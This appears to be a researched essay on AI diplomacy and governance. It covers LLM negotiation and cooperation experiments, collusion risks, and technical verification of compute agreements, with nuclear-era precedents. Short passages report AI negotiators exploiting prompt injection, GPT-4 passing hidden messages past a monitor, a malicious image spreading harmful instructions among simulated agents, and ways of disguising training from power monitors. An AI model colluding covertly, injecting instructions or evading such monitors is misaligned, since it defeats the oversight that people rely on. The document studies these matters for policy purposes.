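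These strategies were not written to fool an inspector, so an 88% success rate is weak evidence of how often a deliberate fake would pass. In a second, more relevant experiment, agents wrote programs to play against each other and could read the opponent's previous program before each new round. Agents told to deceive did not do much better than their opponents. This is encouraging, but all the agents used the same model, and a state with a great deal to gain would try harder.

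### What language models do in negotiations and dilemmas

In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2025), 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators. The agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini, then held about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, a lease and a job. Warm, sympathetic agents reached deals more often than cold ones. They also earned more points overall when the negotiation covered more than one issue. But among negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents got less and dominant agents got more.

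Some agents also benefited from prompt injection, in which one side's message contains text that the other side's model treats as an instruction. Human diplomats don't have this weakness, but a government that let an AI negotiate for it would have to protect the AI from the other side's messages as well as from hackers.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested which rules lead language models to cooperate. Six models played four games in which each player gains by letting others bear the cost of cooperation. The researchers told every model to maximise its own points. They then added different rules to the games:

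- **Repetition.** The same players meet again and remember the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners each round but can see how a new partner has behaved.
- **Mediation.** Players can let a mediator choose for them, and they know in advance what it will do.
- **Contracts.** Players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

In the results below, 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to whichever models score best:

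| Rule | Average result | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with partners' earlier partners shown | 23% | Not calculated |
| Reputation, with only partners' own record shown | 32% | Not calculated |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

In theory, rational players could reach full cooperation under nearly all of these rules, so the large differences show how much the choice of rule matters in practice. Competition between models worsened outcomes when there was no rule but improved them with repetition, mediation or contracts.

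The two most successful rules, contracts and mediation, are the hardest to apply to rival states. The experiment's software carried out every contract and every mediator's plan, but no court can force a great power to pay. Repetition can sustain cooperation without an enforcer. In the racing game above, a state that breaks an agreement gains 1 immediately but loses 1 in every later round if its rival never trusts it again, so restraint is stable as long as each round has at least a 50% chance of being followed by another. Trade disputes easily meet this condition, but a race to build AI that would give the winner permanent dominance might not.

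### Commitments also strengthen threats

A state that can bind itself to keep a promise can also bind itself to carry out a threat. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to ensure nuclear retaliation even if an attack killed its leaders. Because the system relied less on human decisions, it made the threat more believable but also made a false alarm more dangerous. Blackmailers could use the same kind of system to make their threats believable.

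Dafoe and colleagues suggest that commitments needing everyone's consent, such as contracts, may favour cooperation more than commitments that one party can make alone. The commitment in the racing game is fairly safe because it takes effect only if both states choose it, and because the penalty is a return to the race they would have had anyway.

### Does cooperation become collusion?

In the forum post, Hendrycks and a co-author list the criticism that cooperation is too closely linked to collusion to be worth pursuing. Many German petrol stations, for example, adopted pricing algorithms from 2017, and Hammond and colleagues cite a study finding that this raised profit margins by 9% where stations had local competitors and by 28% in markets with exactly two stations. In diplomacy, the rivals Germany and the Soviet Union successfully negotiated a pact in 1939 whose secret terms divided Poland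 between them.

Collusion among AI systems could also defeat safety measures that use one AI to watch another. In one experiment, GPT-4 got hidden messages past an equally capable monitor 26% of the time.

Hendrycks and a co-author reply that the two skills can be separated. Collusion usually depends on secrecy and a closed group, while honesty and a willingness to help strangers support cooperation without helping a cartel. This answers the concerns about hidden messages and the secret pact well, but it works less well for petrol prices, because station owners can see what their rivals charge and can more easily keep prices high without a secret agreement. Whether cooperation does harm depends largely on who is left out, so a treaty tool should at least show how a proposed deal would affect countries that are not part of the negotiations.

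### Do closer ties spread failures?

Another criticism in the post is that cooperation connects systems more tightly, which lets failures spread faster. In May 2010 the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Automated traders made the fall worse, though they did not start it. More recently, researchers simulated up to a million AI agents and found that a single malicious image could spread harmful instructions from agent to agent until it had compromised all of them.

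Conditional commitments can fail in a similar way. Suppose each member of a pact promises restraint only while all the others comply, and each has a 1% chance per year of being innocent but appearing to cheat. With two members, the chance that a false alarm ends the pact in a given year is about 2%. With ten members it is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 0.096, or about 10%

The pact can reduce this danger by requiring an investigation before anyone resumes racing, much as exchanges now halt trading during a sudden fall. Hammond and colleagues also recommend using a variety of AI models, so that one flaw doesn't affect every agent at once. But a delay gives a real cheater more time, and different models may communicate less reliably with each other.

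### Does better bargaining favour the strong?

A powerful state will probably have the best AI negotiator, and the success of dominant agents in the 2025 contest suggests that it could use one to take a larger share. Better bargaining can take away a weak state's share of the gains from peace, but in the territorial example the weak state will not accept less than the 20 it could get by fighting. Better threats can push it below 20 by making its alternative to a deal worse.

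Dafoe and colleagues reply more broadly that if everyone becomes better at coercion, much of the improvement cancels out, whereas everyone gains when everyone becomes better at cooperation. They call this a hypothesis, and it depends on the skills being widely shared. A mediator or model open to all parties, like the one in the seabed talks, fits that condition better than a private negotiator that only one government can afford.

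### Training AI to be helpful instead of good at games

An agent that learns to win negotiation games may also get better at planning and manipulation, a side effect known as a capability externality. Hendrycks and a co-author therefore propose giving models general dispositions to cooperate, such as helping strangers, returning favours and caring whether others achieve their goals. Hammond and colleagues similarly suggest changing training data or methods to make models less vengeful and less inclined to assume that one side's gain is the other's loss. In simple simulations, agents that disliked inequality cooperated more.

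Competition may undo this training. When Tewolde and colleagues ran their games without added rules, GPT-4o was the only model that often cooperated, and it performed so poorly that simulated users abandoned it. Even with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was sometimes too generous. It averaged 56% on the scale above, though with wide uncertainty, while a version of Gemini 3 Flash averaged 114%, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated.

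A government is unlikely to send a negotiator that gives things away, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner argue that an agent acting for someone shouldn't be generous without permission. A helpful disposition suits a mediator better, because a mediator serves both sides and has nothing of its own to concede.

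## Technology for checking compliance with AI agreements

Two states can both want a limit on AI and still refuse to sign one, because neither could tell whether the other was keeping to it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that agreements on AI may therefore depend on *verification*, or checking whether a party is doing what it promised.

Verification can work without being perfect. Suppose a state gains 10 by cheating undetected and loses 40 if inspectors catch it. If they catch it with probability *p*, cheating is worth:

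((1 − p) × 10) − (p × 40) = 10 − 50p

This is negative once *p* exceeds 20%, so inspectors would deter this state even if they missed three cheats out of four. They need a higher detection rate when the prize is bigger, as in the earlier racing game, or when the penalty is weaker. Engineers can raise *p*, but governments decide the penalty. If other countries only protested, and the cheater lost just 2 as a result, inspectors would need a detection rate above 83%.

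### Seismology and the nuclear test ban

Negotiators faced this problem in the late 1950s, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began talks on banning nuclear tests. Tests in the atmosphere released radioactive debris that other countries could collect. The main sign of an underground test was a tremor, which could also come from an earthquake. In 1958 scientists from both sides met in Geneva and outlined a network of more than 150 monitoring stations. New American data soon suggested that small explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the scientists had thought.

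On-site inspections could have settled the doubtful cases. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven a year and the Soviet Union offered three. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that August banned tests everywhere except underground.

The US government then spent heavily on seismology, and detection improved. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but American officials accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. The dispute arose partly because rock under the main Soviet test site carries seismic waves more efficiently than rock in Nevada, so formulas based on American tests overestimated the size of Soviet explosions.

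The two governments addressed this with the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada in August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan in September. They put cables in holes near the bomb and calculated the explosion's power from how fast the shock wave crushed them. Scientists could then compare these measurements with readings from distant seismometers. The two countries agreed new verification rules in June 1990, and the treaty came into force that December, 16 years after it was signed.

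Better measurement helped settle a factual dispute, but the experiment was possible only because relations had improved under Reagan and Gorbachev. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests shows that good monitoring is not enough. Its worldwide monitoring network has detected every announced North Korean test, but the treaty is not in force because several countries, including the United States, have not ratified it.

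### What technical AI governance is for

The seismologists' work is a close parallel to technical AI governance, the technical analysis and tools that support the governance of AI. Reuel and colleagues describe three functions for it:

- **Identifying where to intervene.** Tracking progress in AI-generated video, for example, can show policymakers that they need to deal with deepfakes.
- **Assessing options.** Many policymakers have called for watermarks, hidden signals that mark content as AI-generated. Technical research can show whether the marks survive attempts to remove them.
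- **Creating new options.** Reliable tests that don't require access to a model's inner workings would let outside auditors enforce rules that they can't enforce now.

Verification research mostly creates new options, because it could allow a treaty that neither side would otherwise sign. Baker and colleagues divide the task into checking that a state's declared work follows the rules, that its known data centres do no undeclared work, and that it has no hidden data centres. A state that wanted to cheat would choose the check that is easiest to evade, so a verification regime is only about as strong as its weakest check.

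The rule itself may also be a poor one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) focuses on limits on the computing power used in training, partly because AI safety is too poorly understood for a more direct rule. Inspectors could confirm that everyone had obeyed such a limit without knowing whether the resulting models were safe.

### Counting chips and finding data centres

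Training an AI model doesn't send a signal through the Earth as an explosion does, so inspectors would have to look for the chips. New chips are fairly easy to follow because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the specialised memory, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the most advanced chip-printing machines.

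Chips that companies have already sold are a bigger problem. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Much of the remainder is probably traceable too, but about a million chips could still have no known owner. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the chips.

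Satellites can find large sites mainly by their cooling equipment. The table measures computing power in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip released in 2022:

| Size of site | Power use | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or chillers too large for an ordinary building of that size |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
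| 100 H100s | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Sites that a state tried to hide might be harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could confidently rule out a hidden site equivalent to 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though intelligence agencies may have better methods than public researchers.

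Better algorithms keep reducing the computing power AI needs to reach a given ability. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden sites to fail before other parts of verification. An agreement reached while dangerous AI still needs a huge data centre would be much easier to check than one reached later.

### Checking where a chip is

A chip can help prove its location by answering a message from a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server sending the message, the signal has covered at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Repeating the test with several servers narrows the chip's location to the area where their circles overlap. The chip signs each answer with a secret key so that another device can't easily answer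 for it.

The check shows where the key is, so it fails if someone extracts the key from the chip or takes control of a server. Slowing the answer only makes the chip look farther away. Unusually fast private cables can make it look closer than it is if inspectors assume ordinary internet speeds. The method also can't track a chip that is switched off in a warehouse or on a ship.

This is one of the more mature methods. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that engineers have built a basic prototype for the H100 and that Nvidia is developing its own version. It estimates that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a test of the same principle on rented cloud chips. One of 169 servers gave a physically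 impossible answer because its recorded location was wrong, but the method could discard that answer by comparing it with the others.

The US Congress is considering a Chip Security Act that would require exported AI chips to have a way of showing whether smugglers have diverted them. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do it. Nvidia did not confirm this. The disagreement fits Critch's argument that companies can more easily resist a rule when the methods for meeting it don't yet exist.

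### Measuring power

Once inspectors know where a data centre is, they need to know what its chips are doing. An agreement might allow a company to run existing models but not to train new ones. Training draws power differently from running a model because it repeatedly updates the model's weights, and each update causes a brief dip in the current.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their program distinguished between training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it.

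They then disguised training in four ways and made another 680 recordings. They tested a program on each disguise after preparing it for the other three. It caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, but it caught the fourth, which mixed small updates with ordinary use of the model, only 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule to detect the dip in current raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%.

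Another approach is to record only permitted work and flag anything unfamiliar, so that inspectors don't have to predict how an operator will cheat. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this with 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200 GPU. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

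The monitor's weakness is its reliance on the original recording. If inspectors forget to include a permitted activity, the monitor usually raises constant alarms and they notice the mistake. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can learn to treat training as permitted and raise no alarm when it happens again. Running some training as a test exposed some of these failures, but not all.

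Both experiments used a single chip. In a data centre with 10,000 chips, monitors that each raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours would together raise more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would need to combine signals from many chips, and neither experiment shows how well that would work.

A chip's power use is a much better guide to what kind of computing it has done than to how much. Some calculations use far more energy than others, so the same amount of energy can support very different amounts of computation. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham found that power readings alone put only a weak limit on how much computation could be hidden. The limit became much tighter when inspectors could also rerun the declared work under the same conditions.

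### Monitoring the network

Chips that train a large model together have to exchange data constantly. A *network tap* is a device that copies this traffic so inspectors can compare it with the work the operator has declared. It could reveal much more than a power meter about which model the chips are running, but it can't detect work that stays inside a single chip.

Taps are less ready than power probes. Baker and colleagues think engineers could add some versions to existing data centres, but the strongest would need new hardware around the chips. In July 2025 they listed designing suitable taps and analysing the traffic as unsolved problems. Each side would also have to trust that the other had not tampered with the device.

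### Evidence of how a developer trained a model

A developer could instead provide evidence about a finished model. One method, which the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023, works roughly like this:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model and gives inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of it. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the model, but the developer can't change the copy later without the inspectors noticing.
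2. Inspectors choose a few stretches of the training at random.
3. They rerun those stretches with the declared data and code, on computers that both sides trust.
4. They check that each result matches the next saved copy.

This is good evidence that the model came from the declared training, but it can't rule out that the developer trained a second model elsewhere. Inspectors therefore also need to account for the rest of the computing power. If they estimate that a data centre did 100 units of work, give or take 5, and the declared projects explain 80, then at least 15 units still need an explanation.

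A developer might also design false data and code that pass the check. Honest reruns can differ slightly because chips round numbers in different ways, so inspectors have to allow a margin that a cheater could exploit. A purely cryptographic proof would make reruns unnecessary, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) places such proofs among the least mature of 20 hardware-related methods.

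### Meters and locks inside chips

A meter inside each chip could count its calculations and report when a training run passed an agreed limit. Some designs would also stop the chip when its licence ran out. Nvidia's H100 chips already have counters for their calculations, but Nvidia built them for finding faults, and a determined cheater could defeat them.

One proposed design would put 10,000 small security blocks on each chip using less than 1% of its transistors, so space on the chip is not the main obstacle. A state with full control of a chip can take it apart or attack its software, and a state that buys chips from a rival may suspect that they contain a hidden way to spy on it or switch the chips off. No chip can resist every attack, so Ansari suggests aiming for hardware that shows signs of tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors use.

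Ansari cites estimates that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If leading chip companies had started in April 2026, the meters would be in wide use between late 2031 and early 2034. The methods a treaty needs most are generally the furthest from ready.

### Inspectors and insiders

Inspections need no new technology, but people can fool inspectors. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men connected with the server company Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. In the alleged scheme, as Avellar and Grunewald describe it, the smugglers filled a site with fake servers with copied serial-number labels, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Inspectors can guard against fake servers by switching servers on and checking the keys inside the chips.

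Inspections also work better when smugglers can't predict them. In a blog post, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill requires only "periodic" inspections, which would give smugglers time to move chips if they knew the schedule.

Inspectors could also pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to a nearby embassy. If the owner has secretly sold 10% of its chips, a request for 30 will include at least one missing chip with probability:

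1 − 0.9³⁰ = 0.96, or 96%

If the owner has sold only 1%, the probability falls to 26%. Nobody has used this method for export controls yet, but Avellar and Grunewald rate it as highly effective and think governments could introduce it within about a year.

None of this helps at a site inspectors don't know about. Before 1991, nuclear inspectors in Iraq concentrated on declared facilities and missed a secret weapons programme. Employees may know about a secret site, so Baker and colleagues recommend interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers. Both need little new technology and could start early.

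The chance that someone reports a violation depends on how many people know about it and how loyal they are. If each of 500 workers had an independent 0.5% chance of reporting a violation in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be 92%. With 20 workers, it would be less than 10%. Real workers don't decide independently, since a government can frighten or persuade all of them at once, so the 92% figure is probably too optimistic.

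### Why most alarms may be false

Rare cheating causes the same problem for inspectors as rare intrusions do for network defenders. Suppose 1,000 sites comply with an agreement and two cheat. A test catches 90% of cheats and wrongly flags 1% of honest sites:

- **Real alarms:** 2 × 0.9 = 1.8
- **False alarms:** 1,000 × 0.01 = 10

Only 15% of the roughly 12 alarms point to real violations. A government that treated every alarm as proof would mostly accuse compliant sites, and might abandon a treaty that almost everyone was obeying.

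A second test can greatly reduce false alarms. If inspectors recheck only the flagged sites, using a test that is equally accurate and makes unrelated mistakes, about 1.6 real alarms and 0.1 false ones remain, so 94% are real. However, the two tests together catch only 81% of cheats, because a cheater who passes either test escapes.

Combining different kinds of evidence, such as a power reading and an inspection, is more useful than using two power meters, because the same disguise might fool both meters. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification: features inside chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence.

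### Four political futures

How useful these tools are depends on what governments want. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe four ways that governments might respond to advanced AI. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development. Their ratings of the risks reflect their own judgement:

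| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting authoritarian rule or similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Off Switch and Halt:** countries build the means to stop dangerous AI, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| **US National Project:** the US government races to control advanced AI | High | Low | High | High |
| **Light-Touch:** companies lead, with little government involvement | High | High | Medium | Medium |
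| **Threat of Sabotage:** rivals threaten to disrupt each other's projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

A halt would need nearly every tool in this section, including better ways to find small hidden sites. In a US National Project, the government could use location checks to keep chips away from China without an agreement between the two countries. The government would also want to measure its lead, although revealing rivals' capabilities can make a close race more dangerous.

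Under the Threat of Sabotage, each side has to see what the other is building early enough to interfere. Chip tracking would help, but a list of data centres shared to reassure treaty partners could also be used to choose targets. A state might reasonably refuse to share such a list unless it expected the agreement to last.

Barnett and Scher consider monitoring known computing power an important research question in every scenario except Light-Touch, the one they think most resembles the present. Events in 2026 support that comparison. President Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centres on the same day that he and company leaders signed the White House Accord, The Straits Times reported in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement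 be enforced?* (2026). However, it has no penalties and no limit on training, so even a perfect power monitor would be of little use in checking compliance.

### Secrets and surveillance

A state may reject monitoring that would expose its secrets, even if it intends to comply. Power probes could expose such secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments in which researchers used physical signals from chips to work out a model's design and weights. Other researchers have reconstructed users' text from how a model divided up its work.

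Monitors can be designed to reveal less. Gargiulo and Kulp's program worked almost as well when they kept only one in every 256 measurements, so inspectors might be able to use recordings too coarse to give away much else. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a chip that could prove it was in a permitted area without revealing its exact location. Nuclear negotiators dealt with a similar problem in 1990 by allowing devices that kept the visitors' cables from picking up information about the bomb's design.

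Surveillance of the public is harder to rule out by design. Reuel and colleagues warn that governments could use hardware monitoring to watch people who use chips legitimately. Baker and colleagues would limit verification to projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, and would require several parties to approve any shutdown of chips.

That limit protects most people only while dangerous AI needs thousands of chips. One draft treaty that Koopmanschap and Barten examine would already require monitoring of any group of chips with the computing power of 16 H100s, which is far too small for satellites to find. Checking compliance with such a rule would mean looking inside many ordinary businesses and universities. As AI needs less computing power, both the case for strict monitoring and the objection to it become stronger.

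### Building tools before anyone wants them

Barnett and Scher accept that there is not enough political will for a halt, so they ask governments to first build the ability to stop. Critics could reply that the tools might go unused, as the test-ban treaty's monitoring network partly has. But some have other uses. The United States could use location checks against smuggling now, and learn how well they work before a treaty depends on them. Rivals could develop other tools together, as they did in 1988.

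Delaying work on ways to check compliance is risky because some methods take much longer to prepare than others. After a serious AI accident, governments might agree to a limit within weeks. They could start interviewing staff and inspecting known data centres soon afterwards, but secure meters would take more than five years if nobody had already begun work on them.

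## Sharing safety technology with a rival

A state can sometimes protect itself by making a rival's weapons safer. During the Cold War, a rogue Soviet officer with a nuclear missile could have killed millions of Americans, however well the United States guarded its own missiles. An AI accident in one country could also harm others, for example if a model escaped its developers' control and attacked foreign computer networks.

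But sharing safety technology may reveal how the giver's own systems work, make the rival's systems more powerful, or encourage the rival to use them in riskier ways. Governments have weighed these dangers before with nuclear weapons.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

A *permissive action link* (PAL) is a lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from detonating unless someone enters the right code, so the weapon is useless to a thief or a mutinous officer. American politicians pressed for such locks after touring NATO air bases in 1960, where they found lone American sentries guarding allied aircraft that carried American nuclear bombs. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered PALs for the American nuclear weapons in Europe.

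Early PALs were fairly simple switches and combination locks. Later versions sit deep inside the weapon, where a thief can't easily get around them, and disable the weapon after too many wrong codes. A PAL can't stop a leader who has the code and wrongly believes that an attack has begun.

American officials wanted the Soviet Union to put locks on its nuclear weapons too. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the idea in a public speech at the University of Michigan. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), the United States could share basic designs for these locks, called permissive action links (PALs), because both sides saw the benefit of preventing accidental escalation and because early PALs were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information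 about weapons.

Officials have begun to ask for something similar for AI. Lawder (2026) reports in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that the two countries planned a protocol of best practices to stop non-state groups from exploiting powerful models. Like a PAL, the protocol would help prevent unauthorized use of a dangerous technology. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) makes the comparison with PALs directly, and suggests that the United States may again want to make its competitors safer out of self-interest.

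The comparison is imperfect because, as RAND also points out, helping to make Chinese AI safer could make it more capable. A PAL doesn't increase a bomb's explosive power, but a method that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, including to an army.

### Why the United States shared some devices and withheld others

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied when states share this kind of technology in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). Ding compared four American decisions about whether to help another country with nuclear safety and security:

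| Country | Period | Technology | Contact between nuclear scientists | Did the United States share it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–1963 | Basic | Little | Yes |
| China | 1990–1999 | Complex | Limited | No |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex | Little | No |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex | Extensive | Yes |

Ding's explanation depends on *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that people gain through practice and can't fully write down. McNaughton could explain the principle of a basic lock in a speech. Complex devices are harder to share, as an advanced PAL shows:

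1. The lock is hard to bypass only if engineers design it into the weapon.
2. To help with the design, foreign engineers have to discuss how the weapon works. The receiving country may reveal its weapons' weaknesses, and the giver may reveal its own designs.
3. Written instructions are not enough, so the engineers have to meet repeatedly and solve problems together.
4. Neither government will allow this unless it trusts the other side's engineers to keep to the agreed subject. They can build that trust by first working together on something less sensitive.

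American and Russian scientists had been in contact for years before their governments signed an agreement in December 1994 on exchanging information about the safety and security of warheads. Some had met during the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, when each side measured one of the other's nuclear explosions. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the two countries' weapons laboratories ran joint experiments in basic physics and then worked together on protecting nuclear material.

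Contact with China was more fragile. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026), a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, recalls that the United States and China pursued scientific cooperation after their political opening in the early 1970s, and that China was "eager to learn". Their weapons laboratories began arms control exchanges in 1994, but these ended in 1999, the year a committee of the US Congress accused China of stealing American nuclear secrets.

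The United States had a strong motive to help Pakistan secure its weapons after the attacks of September 2001, because it feared that terrorists might obtain one. It paid for fences, detectors and training but did not share its advanced locks. Pakistani officials suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden "kill switch" that would let the United States turn off their weapons.

Four cases are too few to rule out other explanations. Russia in the 1990s was friendlier than the Soviet Union had been, and American officials were alarmed that criminals might steal its nuclear material. Good relations also make exchanges between scientists easier, so it is hard to tell which of the two led to the sharing. In Pakistan's case, the Non-Proliferation Treaty was a legal obstacle, because it limits the help that can be given to countries outside the five nuclear powers it recognises. China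 is one of the five, so the treaty does less to explain why the United States refused to help China. But by the late 1990s, fear of espionage might have stopped the Americans from sharing even a simple device.

If Ding is right, governments that wait for an AI crisis before introducing their engineers will be able to share only simple things. A published training method is like an early PAL, because anyone can read about it. Protecting a data centre from foreign spies depends much more on experience and knowing the details of the site. RAND also concludes from PALs that contact between experts now may be critical to cooperation later.

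### Could safer weapons lead to riskier deployment?

A government that trusts its locks may send weapons to more bases or keep more of them ready to fire. Suppose a rival has 100 nuclear weapons in the field, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of unauthorised use:

| Weapons in the field | Yearly risk per weapon | Chance of at least one unauthorised use in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100, without locks | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
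| 100, with locks | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000, with locks | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |

If the rival deploys ten times as many weapons because it has the locks, the risk of unauthorised use returns to its original level, and the rival has 900 more weapons that it could fire on purpose.

This is a case of risk compensation, and the size of the effect depends on how cautious the rival was before. Pakistan reportedly stored its warheads apart from its missiles. Locks might have encouraged it to keep complete weapons with its troops, where officers could fire them sooner in a crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union already had many weapons ready to use in 1962, so they had less caution to lose. The United States did keep adding nuclear weapons in Europe, and had about 7,000 there by the late 1960s, but it is hard to say whether the locks contributed.

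An army that has avoided AI systems because they are easy to hijack might start using them if a rival helped secure them.

### Four risks of cooperating on AI safety

Bucknall and colleagues ask which kinds of AI safety research rivals could do together without harming their own security, a narrower question than Ding's. They identify four risks.

- **Advancing AI in general.** Safety research can have capability externalities, which a state might want to keep for itself.
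- **Advancing the rival's AI.** A country that is behind may learn more from joint work than the leader does, or gain access to better computers and researchers.
- **Exposing secrets.** To study whether AI could attack a country's power grid, for example, researchers might need to know where the grid is weak.
- **Giving openings for harm.** A partner could hide a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software, or use shared computers for something dangerous.

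Advances can spread this way through ordinary scientific cooperation. Microsoft opened a research lab in China in 1998, and in 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced deep learning worldwide. The lab's first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded 01.AI, a leading Chinese AI company.

Bucknall and colleagues then compare four areas of research. *Verification methods* check claims about an AI system or the computers behind it. *Protocols* are written procedures and best practices. *Infrastructure* means the software and computers that safety researchers use, and *evaluations* are tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. Their assessment comes out roughly as follows:

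| Area | Advances AI in general | Advances the rival's AI | Exposes secrets | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Unlikely in most cases | Avoidable in many cases | Possible, through details of chips or data centres | Possible, through backdoors |
| Protocols | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Avoidable by choosing the subject | Little, apart from political manipulation |
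| Infrastructure | Possible, since tools have many uses | Possible, but hard to hide | Possible if it builds on national systems | Serious, through misuse or backdoors |
| Evaluations | Unlikely, except indirectly | Possible, through testing techniques | Depends on the subject | Depends on how much access testers get |

Protocols are well suited to sharing with a rival because they mostly record what everyone involved already knows. Nobody has to give a foreign partner access to a computer system or invent anything. The remaining danger is political, because governments and companies often try to write international standards that favour their own products.

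Verification methods are suited to sharing for a different reason. Verification can be limited to confirming a claim the other side has already heard, whereas an evaluation may reveal something new about a model, such as an unexpected hacking ability. For instance, inspectors might check how much computing power a training run used without learning how to train a better model. The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed planes over each other's territory, set a similar limit by allowing only certified sensors with an agreed resolution.

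Joint work on verification gives each side more reason to trust the resulting device, because its own engineers helped build it. But a partner could secretly design the device to show compliance when there is none. Bucknall and colleagues suggest guarding against this by publishing the designs and paying people who find flaws.

The case for verification is still weaker than the case for protocols. Engineers may need detailed knowledge of a rival's chips to build a meter into them, and inspectors may notice a data centre's security measures. Ding's reasoning also implies that such hardware is a complex technology that requires years of contact before it can be shared. RAND is more cautious than Bucknall and colleagues, and suggests it may be safer to avoid technical cooperation and concentrate on risk management protocols or incident reporting.

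Bucknall and colleagues did not try to measure the benefits of cooperation in each area. A topic can be safe to discuss because it has little effect, so a government would also need to ask how much the joint work could reduce risk.

### Biological weapons tests and incident reports

Suppose the United States and China considered developing a joint test of whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon. The test would be unlikely to advance AI much by itself, but it would raise the other three concerns:

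- **The rival's AI.** Testers try to get the best performance they can from a model, and their techniques may be useful elsewhere. Telling language models to "think step by step", for example, greatly improved their results on many tasks. A good score on the test would also show a weapons programme that its model was getting better.
- **Secrets.** The questions could reveal which steps specialists find most difficult, and the answers could reveal how to get past them.
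- **Openings for harm.** If the countries tested models together, each might have to give foreign officials privileged access to its companies' systems.

The two countries could share the parts of the test that contain no biology, such as how to check that a model hadn't seen the questions during training. Each country would then write its own questions and tell the other only whether a model had passed an agreed threshold. This would protect the secrets, but neither side could be sure that the other's questions were difficult enough. Secure testing systems that keep the test data private might eventually help with this problem, but they are still early prototypes.

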